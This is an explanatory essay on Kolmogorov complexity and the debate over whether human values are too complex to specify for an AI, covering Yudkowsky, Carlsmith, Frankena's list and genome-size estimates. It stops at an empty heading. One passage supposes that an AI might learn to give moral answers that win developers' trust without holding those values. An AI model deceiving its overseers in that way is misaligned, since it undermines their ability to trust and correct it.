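# Short Descriptions of Human Values and the Difficulty of Specifying Them

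## How description length is measured

Human values are the things people care about, such as health, friendship, fairness, play and knowing the truth, and no one has a complete list of them. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether developers could describe these values precisely enough for a machine to act on them, and many answer that the values are too complex. Critics reply that every adult grew from a fertilised egg whose genome would fit in a small computer file, and that so small a file cannot give rise to anything very complex. Both sides appeal to complexity, but the first is looking at adult values and the second at the genome.

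Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes on the risks of AI, warns in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence* against confusing the everyday and mathematical senses of "complexity". In everyday use the word suggests many moving parts, but in mathematics it means the size of the smallest program that produces a given pattern, so something with an enormous number of parts can be simple. Yudkowsky's example is the universe. A program that simulates all of it needs only the laws of physics, and he uses 500 bits as a placeholder for their length.

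### The shortest program

Three people independently arrived at the mathematical measure now named after Kolmogorov. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, traces Ray Solomonoff's 1964 version to an interest in induction, Andrey Kolmogorov's 1965 version to an interest in information, and Gregory Chaitin's 1966 version to an interest in randomness.

Take a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program, and write programs for it as strings of 0s and 1s. If |p| is the length of a program p, then the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

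$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. The definition puts no limit on running time, so a short program counts as short even if nobody could wait for it to finish. Mathematicians distinguish a "plain" version from a "prefix" version, in which each program must mark its own end. The two differ by an amount that grows no faster than the logarithm of the string's length, too little to matter to a question about values.

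Two strings of equal length can stand at opposite ends of the scale. If a string repeats 01 a million times, it has two million bits, but "print 01 a million times" describes it completely. Almost the whole cost lies in stating the number of repetitions, and even that is cheap: Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, notes that a million is just 10 to the power 6. Now toss a coin two million times and write down the results. The string will almost certainly contain no pattern that a program could exploit, and the best program will consist of the string itself behind an instruction to print it. That last method works for any string, which gives a ceiling:

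$$K(x) \le |x| + c,$$

where c is the cost of the print instruction. Pure noise therefore has the highest complexity of all, which is one sign of how far the measure lies from the everyday notion.

Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves that for any computable function f there is a constant c such that K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c for every x on which f is defined, so applying f adds at most a fixed amount of complexity. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates an artificial biology, lets 10⁴⁴ organisms compete in it, and prints the organism with the highest score. The winner might be very intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity cannot exceed the length of the program, because running the program is one way of describing the winner. If the programmer made a few million random changes, the complexity would rise sharply, because any exact description would have to list them.

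### What the choice of language costs

K(x) depends on the language in which people write the programs, though only up to a constant. Suppose that a Python program of L bits prints x. Put a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of it, and the result is a LISP program that prints x and has length L plus the length of the interpreter. The interpreter is the same whatever x may be. The argument runs equally well in the other direction, so there is a number b with

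$$|K_{\text{LISP}}(x) - K_{\text{Python}}(x)| \le b \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This is the invariance theorem. Shen compares the construction to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that includes its own decompression program in case the recipient lacks one.

Kolmogorov thought that for reasonable languages the constant would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes his remark that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is therefore practically unique. The choice of language matters more for short objects. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, points out that any given sequence can be made minimally complex by choosing a machine with that sequence built in.

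The problem has arisen in practice. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), estimated the complexity of very short strings by running small Turing machines (Turing's idealised computers) and recording how often each string came out. They acknowledge that the constant can matter a lot for short strings. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, objects that their estimates are below about 20 bits, while the constant in the theorem they rely on is much larger than 100.

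The same trick would work for human values. Someone could design a programming language in which a single instruction means "rank these outcomes as humanity would", and in that language human values would have a one-word description. The interpreter would contain all the information about those values. A figure for the complexity of values is therefore informative only if it is large compared with the constant, or if nobody designed the language with values in mind.

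### Conditional complexity

Often the recipient of a description already has something to work from. Shen asks the reader to imagine sending a string x to a friend in as few bits as possible when she already holds a similar string y. The conditional complexity of x given y is

$$K(x \mid y) = \min\{|p| : U(p, y) = x\},$$

the length of the shortest program that prints x when y comes free as input. If y is the first edition of a textbook and x the second, the program need contain little more than the corrections.

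Conditional complexity never exceeds K(x) by more than a constant, because a program may ignore y. How much y can save also has a limit. One way to print x from nothing is first to produce y and then to use it, which gives

$$K(x) \le K(y) + K(x \mid y) + O(\log n),$$

where n is the length of the longer string and the last term pays for marking where one part of the program ends and the next begins. A small y can therefore save little. An enormous y, such as a library or a complete record of a human brain, can make an object cheap that is very expensive from nothing. A person who finds it easy to tell a friend what matters in life is relying on a K(x | y) in which y is the friend, and the ease of the conversation is no guide to K(x).

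### Upper bounds only

No program can compute K. The proof is a rigorous version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described in twenty syllables or less", a phrase that itself describes the number in fewer than twenty. Suppose a program M could compute K(x) for every x. A second program could then go through the strings in order, use M on each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds some number B. By Bédard's count, this second program needs a fixed number of bits for M and the surrounding instructions, plus about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits to write down B. Say the fixed part is 10,000 bits and B is 20,000. Writing down B then takes about 30 bits, so a program of about 10,030 bits prints a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist.

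Trying every program in order of length and stopping at the first that prints x does not work in general, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all in advance. Vitányi explains that one can instead run every program of up to |x| + c bits for a limited number of steps, record the shortest that has printed x so far, and then raise the limit. The estimate eventually falls to K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. For any step limit and any margin, there are infinitely many strings for which the estimate is still too high by more than that margin.

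*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that exhibiting a program establishes an upper bound on complexity, but nobody can in general certify that the program is the shortest. Chaitin showed that no proof can establish that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold, which depends on the axioms and the language. Shen roughly estimates that this threshold is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices. A string produced by a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity above 100,000 bits, yet no proof in ordinary arithmetic or set theory can establish this about that particular string.

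The same imbalance applies to the dispute over human values. Someone who thinks they have a short description could in principle settle the matter by producing it, but someone who thinks they need millions of bits can never prove this mathematically and has to argue from plausibility.

### Pi and the Mandelbrot set

The digits of pi show how far an upper bound can lie from the truth. Bédard takes the first ten billion of them. Counted by frequency they look like the output of a fair ten-sided die, and a code built on those frequencies needs more than 33 billion bits. The sender could transmit a formula instead, such as

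$$\pi = 4\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^n}{2n+1},$$

with an instruction to print ten billion digits. (Summed term by term, this series would not yield them within the age of the universe, but K ignores running time.) A practical version exists on a smaller scale. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution’s Speed* mentions a program in the language C that generates the first 15,000 digits from 133 characters. At eight bits a character that is 1,064 bits, where a digit-by-digit code would take nearly 50,000.

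An ordinary compression program could not shorten the digits of pi. Vitányi uses such programs to approximate K for everyday data, on the stated assumption that the data contain no hidden mathematical construct like pi. Failure to compress something is evidence of high complexity only to the extent that the search would have found a short description if one existed. Moral philosophers have long looked for a compact rule behind human values without agreeing on one. How strongly that failure suggests that values are complex depends on whether a generator of values would leave traces they could recognise, or would be as well hidden as the formula is in the digits of pi.

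The Mandelbrot set is a shape in the plane of complex numbers, with swirls that keep appearing at every magnification. One sentence defines it: a number c belongs to the set if the sequence that starts at 0 and repeatedly replaces z by z² + c never runs off to infinity. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, uses an image of the set as his example of something that looks complex but contains little information. There may be no algorithm that can decide in finite time exactly which points belong to the set, a point that *Strong Determinism* (2022), a philosophical paper on laws of nature, takes from Roger Penrose. But a short program can still draw a picture of the set at a fixed resolution, using a fixed number of repetitions for each point.

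Now cut out one small swirl and ask for a program that draws only that. The obvious program contains the rule and also the place to look:

$$K(\text{piece}) \le K(\text{whole}) + K(\text{address}) + c.$$

If the swirl appears only at a magnification where each of its two coordinates needs 100 decimal digits, the address takes about 660 bits, which may well be longer than the rule. A piece can therefore have a longer description than the whole, but it doesn't always. A window entirely inside the black body of the set is a plain black rectangle, which can be described without the Mandelbrot rule. Yudkowsky applies the point to the Earth, which he takes to be far more complex than the universe that contains it, because singling out one planet requires a great deal of information beyond the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, a process that could have produced many different sets of values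 may have a short description while any one of those sets has a much longer one.

Arbital also gives the example of a program that prints every possible book in order, which is much shorter than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*. A reader's comment on the entry objects that this assumes the shortest program for the play works by finding it in the library of all books. The comparison doesn't need that assumption. It needs only that no program as short as the one that prints every book happens to print the play, and a simple count shows why such a program is very unlikely to exist.

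### Why most strings have no short description

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Call a string compressible by c bits if some program of length n − c or less prints it. The number of such programs is at most the number of bit strings of those lengths:

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-c} = 2^{\,n-c+1} - 1 < 2^{\,n-c+1}.$$

Each program prints at most one string. Many print none, because they never stop, or print a string of some other length, or duplicate the work of another program, and all of this only lowers the count. So fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁺¹ of the 2ⁿ strings are compressible by c bits, which is a fraction below

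$$\frac{2^{\,n-c+1}}{2^{\,n}} = 2^{\,1-c}.$$

Whatever the length n, fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits or more, and fewer than one in 500,000 by 20 or more. Bédard counts only programs strictly shorter than n − c bits, which halves the bound to 2⁻ᶜ. Shen asks why nobody should buy software whose maker promises to shrink every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size or less. Among files of a million bits, the fraction that any method could shrink that far is below 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹. The same count applies when programs receive a free input y, so for any y fixed beforehand, most strings are also incompressible given y.

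Arbital applies the same reasoning to *Romeo and Juliet*. There are more than a trillion strings of 40 bits, so the first trillion Turing machines cannot print them all, and the play's text is vastly longer than 40 bits. One of these machines could print it word for word, but that is extremely improbable.

The counting argument shows that compressible strings are rare, so a string produced by coin tosses is very unlikely to be one. It can't establish that a particular string is incompressible. The first million binary digits of pi, for example, can be generated by a much shorter program. Human values came from evolution, upbringing and culture rather than random selection, and counting can't settle whether those processes made them compressible.

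### Values as an object to be described

To apply any of this to values, one has to say what x is. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff observe that the theory extends from strings to any kind of finite object on which computers can operate, and Tegmark describes the usual extension to functions: the complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that, given any point and a required accuracy, returns the function's value at that point to that accuracy. Let V be a function that assigns to each situation or outcome s, out of some stated range S, a number that is higher the better s is. With a tolerance ε, the description length of V is

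$$K_\varepsilon(V) = \min\{|p| : |U(p,s) - V(s)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for all } s \in S\}.$$

*On the Complexity of some Geometrical Objects* (2012) treats shapes in much the same way, by looking for the smallest program whose output approximates a shape to a given precision. A looser tolerance can only shorten the description or leave it unchanged. The crudest description of preferences is a table that records which outcome is better in every pair. For a million outcomes, the table has about 500 billion one-bit entries, but if the preferences are consistent, they form a single ranking, which takes fewer than 20 million bits. Any further regularity in what people value would shorten the description again. The formula can be applied only after someone has settled whose values V represents, which situations belong to S, and how to write a situation down as input. The program must also come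 within ε in every situation. If the tolerance applied only to the average error, a much shorter program might qualify, and it could be accurate in ordinary situations but badly misjudge the rare ones in which the most is at stake.

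## The claim that human values are complex

The complexity-of-value thesis concerns object-level specification, in which programmers directly state what is valuable. In Arbital's *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that receives no further data from people after its makers finish it. He argues that for such an AI to act well, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of information in Kolmogorov's sense, and that a goal only a few lines long would almost certainly lead it to do things people would reject. He sets aside what he calls "meta" solutions, in which the AI finds out what people want by studying or asking them. His formal version of the thesis also covers only specifications that developers could reliably find and acceptably use.

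It goes beyond another claim of his, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very capable AI could pursue almost any goal, even one as pointless as making as many paperclips as possible. Someone can accept that and still expect a good AI to be easy to build. If human values took hardly more code to specify than the goal of making paperclips, a well-meaning developer could simply write them in.

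### Frankena's list

Yudkowsky's argument that human values take far more code to specify begins with a list by the moral philosopher William Frankena of eighteen things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. They include pleasure, health, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, achievement, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation.

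Attempts to shorten such a list usually claim that people want one thing only as a means to another, for example freedom for the sake of happiness. Yudkowsky tests this kind of claim by asking what an agent would do if it cared only about happiness. A weak agent might give people more freedom, because slightly freer people are slightly happier, but a powerful one would have better options and would fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness, which have no use for freedom. He thinks Jeremy Bentham failed to reduce all human value to pleasure, and that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber failed to reduce it to ever better compression of sensory data.

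In philosophy, monism is the view that there is one basic kind of good, and pluralism is the view that there are several. *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, a handbook chapter, separates this dispute from a similar one about duty, in which Mill and Kant each proposed a single supreme principle and W. D. Ross proposed a list. The number of basic goods doesn't determine their complexity in bits. Eighteen goods that each took one line of code to define would have a shorter description than a single good that took a million lines.

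Frankena's own wording of the list is about 600 characters long, or under 5,000 bits. It can be that short because its readers already know what friendship and justice are, so its complexity is low conditional on what an educated adult knows. Yudkowsky claims that nobody could encode the list in a page of Python, because many of its terms have no short definition that separates the forms worth having from the rest. He treats the list as a source of intuition and not as proof, which he says would first need an agreed account of what makes something valuable. One such account is reflective equilibrium, the set of judgements a person would hold after revising their principles and intuitions until the two agree.

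His test about freedom and happiness works well against the reductions he tries it on. It does not settle whether something outside the list produces everything on it, just as a formula for pi produces digits that nobody could work out from the digits around them.

### How one criterion led to many drives

Yudkowsky suggests that natural selection produced the values on the list, and he thinks this explains why the list is long. His essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) starts from inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves, including copies passed on through relatives. Natural selection favours genes on this criterion alone. Animals that cared only about fitness would eat because they had worked out that starving prevents reproduction, give up sweets once sweets became harmful, and see no point in sex with contraception.

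Yudkowsky thinks a creature that cared only about reproduction is possible in principle. It wouldn't need a separate drive to eat, because it would know that starvation ends reproduction. It wouldn't need curiosity either, if it knew that ancestors who investigated certain kinds of problem had left more descendants. Such a creature didn't evolve because brains were learning from rewards long before any animal could reason about distant consequences. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. Early brains couldn't follow that chain, but an apple tastes good at once, and the animal only has to work out how to get more apples. So brains evolved rewards for eating, nesting, scaring off competitors, helping siblings and much else, each closely tied to behaviour and only loosely tied to reproduction.

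When the ancestors of humans became able to plan, they planned how to get the things their brains already rewarded. This took a small change to existing brains. Replacing those rewards with the single goal of reproducing would have required rewriting the whole system at once, which mutation and selection cannot do. The goal would also have been useless without a great deal of knowledge. Nobody had the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and biologists have worked out many of the causes of reproductive success only in the last hundred years. Humans therefore love sugar, their children, status, music and learning, even when none of these helps them reproduce.

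The argument is strong against the theory that people care only about reproductive success, since contraception would then be hard to explain. It also removes one reason to expect a single human goal, since a single selection criterion evidently need not produce one. But it doesn't measure how much information the drives contain. Yudkowsky's phrase "a thousand shards of desire" is a figure of speech, not a count, and the rewards he describes are those an infant brain starts with, before learning and culture add to them. His account of how the drives arose is also quite short.

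### Why truth-finding is supposed to be different

Natural selection shaped human reasoning only through problems such as finding fruit trees, recognizing poisonous snakes and working out who was plotting against whom, yet humans can now predict the motions of planets. Yudkowsky's explanation is that finding the truth has a simple core. An ideal reasoner needs little more than a preference for simpler hypotheses and a rule for adjusting its confidence based on evidence. Creatures that got hard questions right often enough to survive had picked up part of that core, which also worked on questions as remote from their lives as general relativity. He expects AI trained to be accurate on many kinds of problems to generalize in the same way.

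He argues that value has no such core, and that an AI that behaves well on problems A, B and C may go badly wrong on a very different problem D. He concludes from this that if an AI starts giving correct moral answers that nobody taught it, developers should think it more likely that the AI has learned to say what makes them trust it than that it has discovered the essence of goodness.

To explain why knowledge has a core and value doesn't, Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, because the predictions that follow from them fail. An agent with bad goals, however, may act on them successfully forever. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, quotes this passage in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. The contrast is a good reason to think that capable minds will agree more about facts than about goals. It isn't a reason to think that human goals take long descriptions,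 since reality doesn't correct a paperclip maximiser either, and its goal is very short to describe. The contrast supports the orthogonality thesis and the prediction about problem D, where many different goals would fit the same training examples, but Yudkowsky needs separate arguments for the number of bits in human values.

### Three sub-claims

He divides the thesis into intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility. Intrinsic complexity is the claim that what people would want an AI to bring about involves many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction will happen to produce good outcomes by another route. Fragility is the claim that a description with small errors loses most of the value.

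To illustrate intrinsic complexity, Yudkowsky imagines a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a person in a perfect simulation. The programmer explains that relationships should be with real people, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmer's answers adds something missing from the earlier ones.

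He calls this a very bad example that may still give the right intuition, and compares the task to writing by hand a rule that recognises pictures of cats. The comparison is apt, but it can also be used against his argument, because programs trained on labelled photographs now recognise cats reliably without anyone having written such a rule. The conversation with the AI shows that the programmer's knowledge is hard to put into words, but that would be true whether or not a short process had produced that knowledge.

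### How far counting supports incompressibility

Yudkowsky's general reason for expecting every reduction to fail is that most strings don't compress. He writes that fewer than 1 in 1024 strings of 1000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, let alone 10.

This is true but much too cautious. A thousand bytes are 8,000 bits, and shortening the string to 990 bytes saves 80 of them. By the counting argument the fraction of strings that any method can shorten by c bits is below 2¹⁻ᶜ, which here gives

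$$2^{1-80} = 2^{-79} \approx \frac{1}{6 \times 10^{23}}.$$

A fraction of 1 in 1024 corresponds to a saving of about ten bits, so the entry may have treated bytes as bits. For compression to 10 bytes, the fraction is below 2⁻⁷⁹¹⁹, which has more than two thousand zeros after the decimal point.

The corrected figure is far more impressive, but it doesn't strengthen the argument about values because the count applies only to randomly drawn strings.

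Human motives are the output of a process, so their complexity is at most that of the process and its starting conditions, plus a constant. Evolution has regularities, such as selection for the same criterion in every generation, and accidents, such as which mutations occurred and which small populations survived. Accidents can add bits, because an exact description of the result has to include their effects. The complexity of human values therefore depends on how many accidents affected them, which can't be determined from the properties of typical strings. The length of the genome can at least limit part of that complexity.

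Counting is evidence against reductions proposed for reasons unconnected with how people came to value things. If a theorist chose a cosmic principle for its elegance, the chance that it also happened to match human values would be negligible. Bentham picked pleasure because it visibly moves people, so his proposal was much more likely to be right than a random guess, and refuting it takes a counterexample such as the wire in the pleasure centre. The main evidence for incompressibility is therefore a series of failed reductions with specific counterexamples. This is decent evidence against the theories philosophers have tried, but weaker evidence against a generator of human values that doesn't look like a moral theory.

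### What happens when something is missing

The length of a description of human values matters more if approximate descriptions work much worse than exact ones, and Yudkowsky argues that they do. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1000 bytes and an AI has 950 of them. He suggests that the AI could achieve 0% of the value rather than 95%, for instance if the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the happiness.

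Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives more examples of minds that lack one human value. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about how discovery, love and helpfulness feel, but not about whether they were real, would live in a permanent dream. A mind that cared about everything except experience might make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them, although he isn't sure such a mind is possible. In another essay from the same period, *In Praise of Boredom*, he writes that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's value.

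He doesn't expect other minds to develop boredom on their own. An agent that wants the highest total reward must divide its time between trying new options and repeating the best one found so far. Once it has tried enough, it should repeat the best one more or less forever. In his view, the human wish for novelty for its own sake comes from the particular history of our species.

Whether 950 bytes are worth 95% or nothing depends on how the parts of value combine. Let the 1000 bytes be twenty definitions of 50 bytes each, and let v₁ to v₂₀ measure, from 0 to 1, how fully a future realises each good. Two possible ways to combine them are

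$$V_{\text{average}} = \frac{v_1 + \dots + v_{20}}{20} \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{product}} = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_{20}.$$

If an AI achieves nineteen of twenty goods perfectly and the twentieth not at all, the average of its scores is 0.95 and the product is 0. Consciousness seems to belong in a product, since on most views no experience has value without it. Many entries on Frankena's list are more like terms in an average. A future without honour or adventure would be poorer, but few people would call it worthless. Yudkowsky says that there is more than one good whose loss alone would destroy all value, but that this is not true of every good. He also says that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved only sympathy, boredom and consciousness, which suggests that a short list, if somebody could define its items, would capture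 part of what people value.

The average can also overstate how good the outcome is. An AI that strongly pursues nineteen goods may use resources that the twentieth needed, and if the twentieth is the absence of suffering, the score for that good could fall far below zero.

Yudkowsky worries that an AI learning from labelled examples could miss 50 bytes of the description of human values because nothing in the examples depended on them. For instance, every happy person in a set of photographs is conscious, so the AI could not learn from the photographs that consciousness is required.

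### Carlsmith's doubts

Carlsmith relays the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values are rather special cases, and asks whether a general argument supports them. The closest he knows of is extremal Goodhart, a variant of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A slightly wrong standard and the true one may agree quite well across a familiar range of options. A powerful AI searches a vastly larger range, where the agreement breaks down. The option that scores best on the wrong standard is then no better by the true one than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to anyone.

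Carlsmith doesn't think this is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. A small calculation shows why this matters. Write an option's score as P = U + E, where U is its true value and E an independent error. If U and E both follow bell curves of the same width around zero, an option with score p has an expected true value of p/2. Searching harder raises p, and the expected true value rises with it. If large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, extreme scores come mostly from extreme errors, and the expected true value falls back towards the average as p grows. The wrong standard wastes half of the gain in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. Yudkowsky's examples give some reason to fear the second case, but they don't establish it for small errors in general.

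The argument also applies to differences between people, which Carlsmith thinks is the more awkward problem. Some of his friends endorse replaying the best experience forever, or living in a simulated paradise. If Yudkowsky is right about fragility and these friends would keep their views after reflection, their ideal future is as worthless to him as paperclips. The same would be true of two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of the best pleasure, or of a person before and after reading a book that changed their mind a little. Carlsmith says Yudkowsky doesn't hold such an extreme view. One could avoid the extreme conclusion by claiming that people would converge after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and so far undefended empirical hypothesis.

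He does expect a great many humans, given power over the future, to produce something much better than paperclips. If so, small differences in values don't always ruin everything, and whatever protects people from one another's errors might protect them from some errors in an AI. For the opposing view, Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that utilitarians, religious believers and libertarians agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, and they agree because they all formed their theories around the same everyday cases. Taken to extremes, those theories lead to wildly different worlds.

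### Values after reflection

The evolutionary argument is about people's motives, and some of those motives don't reflect what people value. Readers of Yudkowsky's essays have objected that most of the complexity could be mere behaviour that people would discard if they reflected for long enough, and that what remained in reflective equilibrium might be simple. Some of the complexity surely is mere behaviour. Nobody would say that a person with Tourette's syndrome values cursing at random, or that a description of the good should specify exactly how easily some people become addicted to gambling.

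Boredom is a harder case. People feel it, but many wish they felt it less. Someone who asks why endlessly repeating one perfect moment would be bad may find only a distaste for things that look too easy, and suspect that this distaste is partly a wish to impress others. The critic concludes that people need a reason to turn a motive into a value, but not to discard one.

One reply is that simplicity, unlike complexity, needs special evidence. Very few of all possible goals are simple, and a mind would have one of those only if something had built it cleanly around an explicit goal. Every part of the human brain contains accidental detail, so on this view, expecting brains to embody a short formula is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Defenders call this kind of argument an antiprediction, a claim that may sound bold but only avoids singling out one unlikely possibility.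 The argument has the same weakness as the count of compressible strings, since it treats a mind's values as a draw from all possible values. It also assumes that the brain's detail bears on what is good. The gambling example shows that some of it doesn't, and the critic can ask why we should think that most of it does.

Another reply is that even the theories that look simplest turn out to be intricate. To apply "Maximise pleasure", somebody has to decide whether a program that stores a bigger number in its reward register feels more pleasure, whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether to add up happiness or average it, and how to compare universes that both contain infinitely much of it. Changing any one of these answers can radically change what the theory recommends. This is a good argument against expecting to write hedonism into a machine soon, but it doesn't show that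 human values are more complex than a hedonist's, because it applies to all values alike. Defenders of the thesis add that utilitarians have had about sixty years to produce a version precise enough to program and haven't done it. Critics answer that until recently few utilitarians had any reason to try.

Some values also lead people to keep them. A person who loves their family is unlikely to become indifferent through reflection, because they want the family to be safe while they reflect. But beliefs can also lead people to keep them, and we don't take this as evidence that the beliefs are true.

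People may also arrive at different values when they reflect. Someone who starts with a strong sense that morality ought to be simple will drop whatever doesn't fit and could end up with something close to a single rule, while someone who starts out wary of oversimplifying will keep most of Frankena's list. If both have reflected properly, the claim that human values are complex is false of the first person. Yudkowsky's evolutionary essay then can't show that everyone who believes their values are simple is mistaken, but it can still support the more modest claim that a future built on their simple rule would be terrible by most other people's standards.

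A simple description of human values is little use to a developer if nobody has found it, because the developer could give an AI only the present uncertainty about those values, which is not at all simple. Whether a simple description exists matters more for long-term plans. A plan to spend decades looking for the description and then write it directly into an AI makes sense if it may be short, but cannot work if it is long.

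Defenders of the thesis sometimes use everyday requests as examples instead of ideals. An AI asked for a cheeseburger should deliver one without killing the neighbour's dog for meat, and this seems to require detailed knowledge of what people mind. In reply, the critic proposes a goal that penalises any significant effect outside a marked area except the arrival of a cheeseburger. This is ingenious, but much of what the programmer would have to define is contained in the word "significant".

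### Values that need few resources

Another objection is that human values are complex, but the future that would best satisfy them need not be. For example, an alien might have all the values of a typical human, plus a much stronger desire to fill the universe with matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. The alien would act like a typical human as long as it couldn't fulfill that desire. But if it gave its values to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become extremely simple, even though the alien's values are slightly more complex than a human's.

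A rich future also doesn't prove that the goal that produced it is complex. The aim of winning at Go takes a line or two to state, but the games that result vary enormously.

Humans may be less unlike the alien than they suppose. Most of what people want seems to need modest resources. Friends, good food and security don't keep improving as their owner acquires a second galaxy, and perhaps only a few desires do grow with resources. Suppose that ten values each add 1 to the total once an AI devotes a single star system to them, and nothing after that, while another value adds 0.001 for every star system. If R is the number of star systems and R is at least 1, then

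$$V(R) = 10 + 0.001R.$$

In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the ten values contribute 10 and the one that grows contributes a hundred million. An AI that knew only about that one would secure all but one ten-millionth of the total. Developers could then write in that value by hand and avoid the dangers of having an AI work out the rest, such as misreading people's preferences.

The objection's proponents note that it assumes that values add together. If consciousness or variety instead multiplies the total, the AI needs those as well, however few resources they take. No one has shown which human values grow with resources. The number of happy lives is a likely candidate, but it again requires a long discussion of what makes happiness worthwhile. The desires that take the most resources may not be the ones with short descriptions.

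Even with these made-up numbers, there would be little reason to leave out the ten modest values. They cover most of what people alive today care about, and an AI could satisfy them fully with one star system in a hundred billion. The only difficulty is describing them.

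## The argument that a small genome generates human values

Critics of the complexity-of-value thesis argue that some of what people value is inborn and that experience supplies the rest. The inborn part comes through the genome, the DNA sequence in the fertilised egg, so its description can't be much longer than that sequence. Developers could then find the inborn part, copy it into a machine, give the machine something like a human upbringing, and expect human values to form. They wouldn't need to define friendship or fairness and list the exceptions.

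In this argument the genome is the main part of a generator, a process that produces human values. An adult's values could look as irregular as the digits of pi and still have a short generator.

### How much the genome can hold

DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, so each letter carries at most two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion of them, usually called base pairs because each letter sits opposite a fixed partner that adds no information. This gives

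$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 775 \text{ million bytes},$$

or 775 MB, slightly more than a compact disc holds. Everyone carries two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little.

Much of this sequence seems to do nothing, and a description could replace it with any convenient filler. How much remains depends on what counts as functional. The ENCODE consortium ran biochemical tests across the genome, and about 80% of it showed activity in at least one of them. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, object that the answer then depends on the choice of experiments and statistical cut-offs. They count a letter as functional only if natural selection currently weeds out harmful changes to it.

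To estimate how many letters meet that test, they compared the genomes of pairs of mammals and measured the distances between neighbouring insertions and deletions. In DNA that no animal needs, these mutations fall roughly at random, and the distances between them follow a predictable distribution. The genomes contained far more long unbroken stretches than that distribution allows. From this surplus, they estimated that selection has protected 8.2% of the human genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%, or 220 to 286 million letters.

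The Zoonomia project later compared 240 mammals and found that selection has constrained at least 11.6% of the genome, or 332 million letters. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports this figure and notes that it is about a third higher than the earlier estimate, which Ponting also worked on. The project could identify roughly 101 million of the constrained letters individually. Its companion paper on disease, *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, puts the total share under some degree of constraint at about 13%.

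| What counts | Letters | Size at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| The whole genome | 3.1 billion | 775 MB |
| DNA active in some ENCODE test (about 80%) | 2.5 billion | 620 MB |
| DNA under selection, Rands and colleagues | 253 million | 63 MB |
| DNA under selection, Zoonomia, in Ponting | at least 332 million | 83 MB |
| Constrained letters that Zoonomia could pinpoint | 101 million | 25 MB |

The smaller figures aren't strict upper limits, because a description that keeps only the functional letters must also include their positions. If the functional 8.2% were scattered at random, listing their positions would take about 0.41 bits for every letter in the genome, or roughly 160 MB, which is more than the letters themselves take. The positions actually take much less space because functional letters cluster. Among the most strongly constrained letters, the median distance to the next is 2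 letters, compared with 24 if they were placed at random. Two bits per letter is also more than necessary, since at many positions more than one letter would work equally well.

None of this identifies the DNA that matters for values, and nobody can say which letters lead people to care about fairness. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of the protected DNA outside protein-coding regions has appeared or disappeared in roughly the last 130 million years, and that only 2.2% of the human genome has remained protected in both humans and mice. Ponting adds that a genome sequence alone reveals little about what makes a species distinctive.

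The 63 MB ceiling is also high compared with the amounts of information in dispute. It is about 500 million bits, a hundred thousand times the length of Frankena's list of eighteen goods, which takes under 5,000 bits to write down. Someone who thinks human values take ten million bits to describe can accept every figure in the table. To challenge the complexity-of-value thesis, a critic has to show that only a small part of the genome bears on values.

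### Wentworth's estimate

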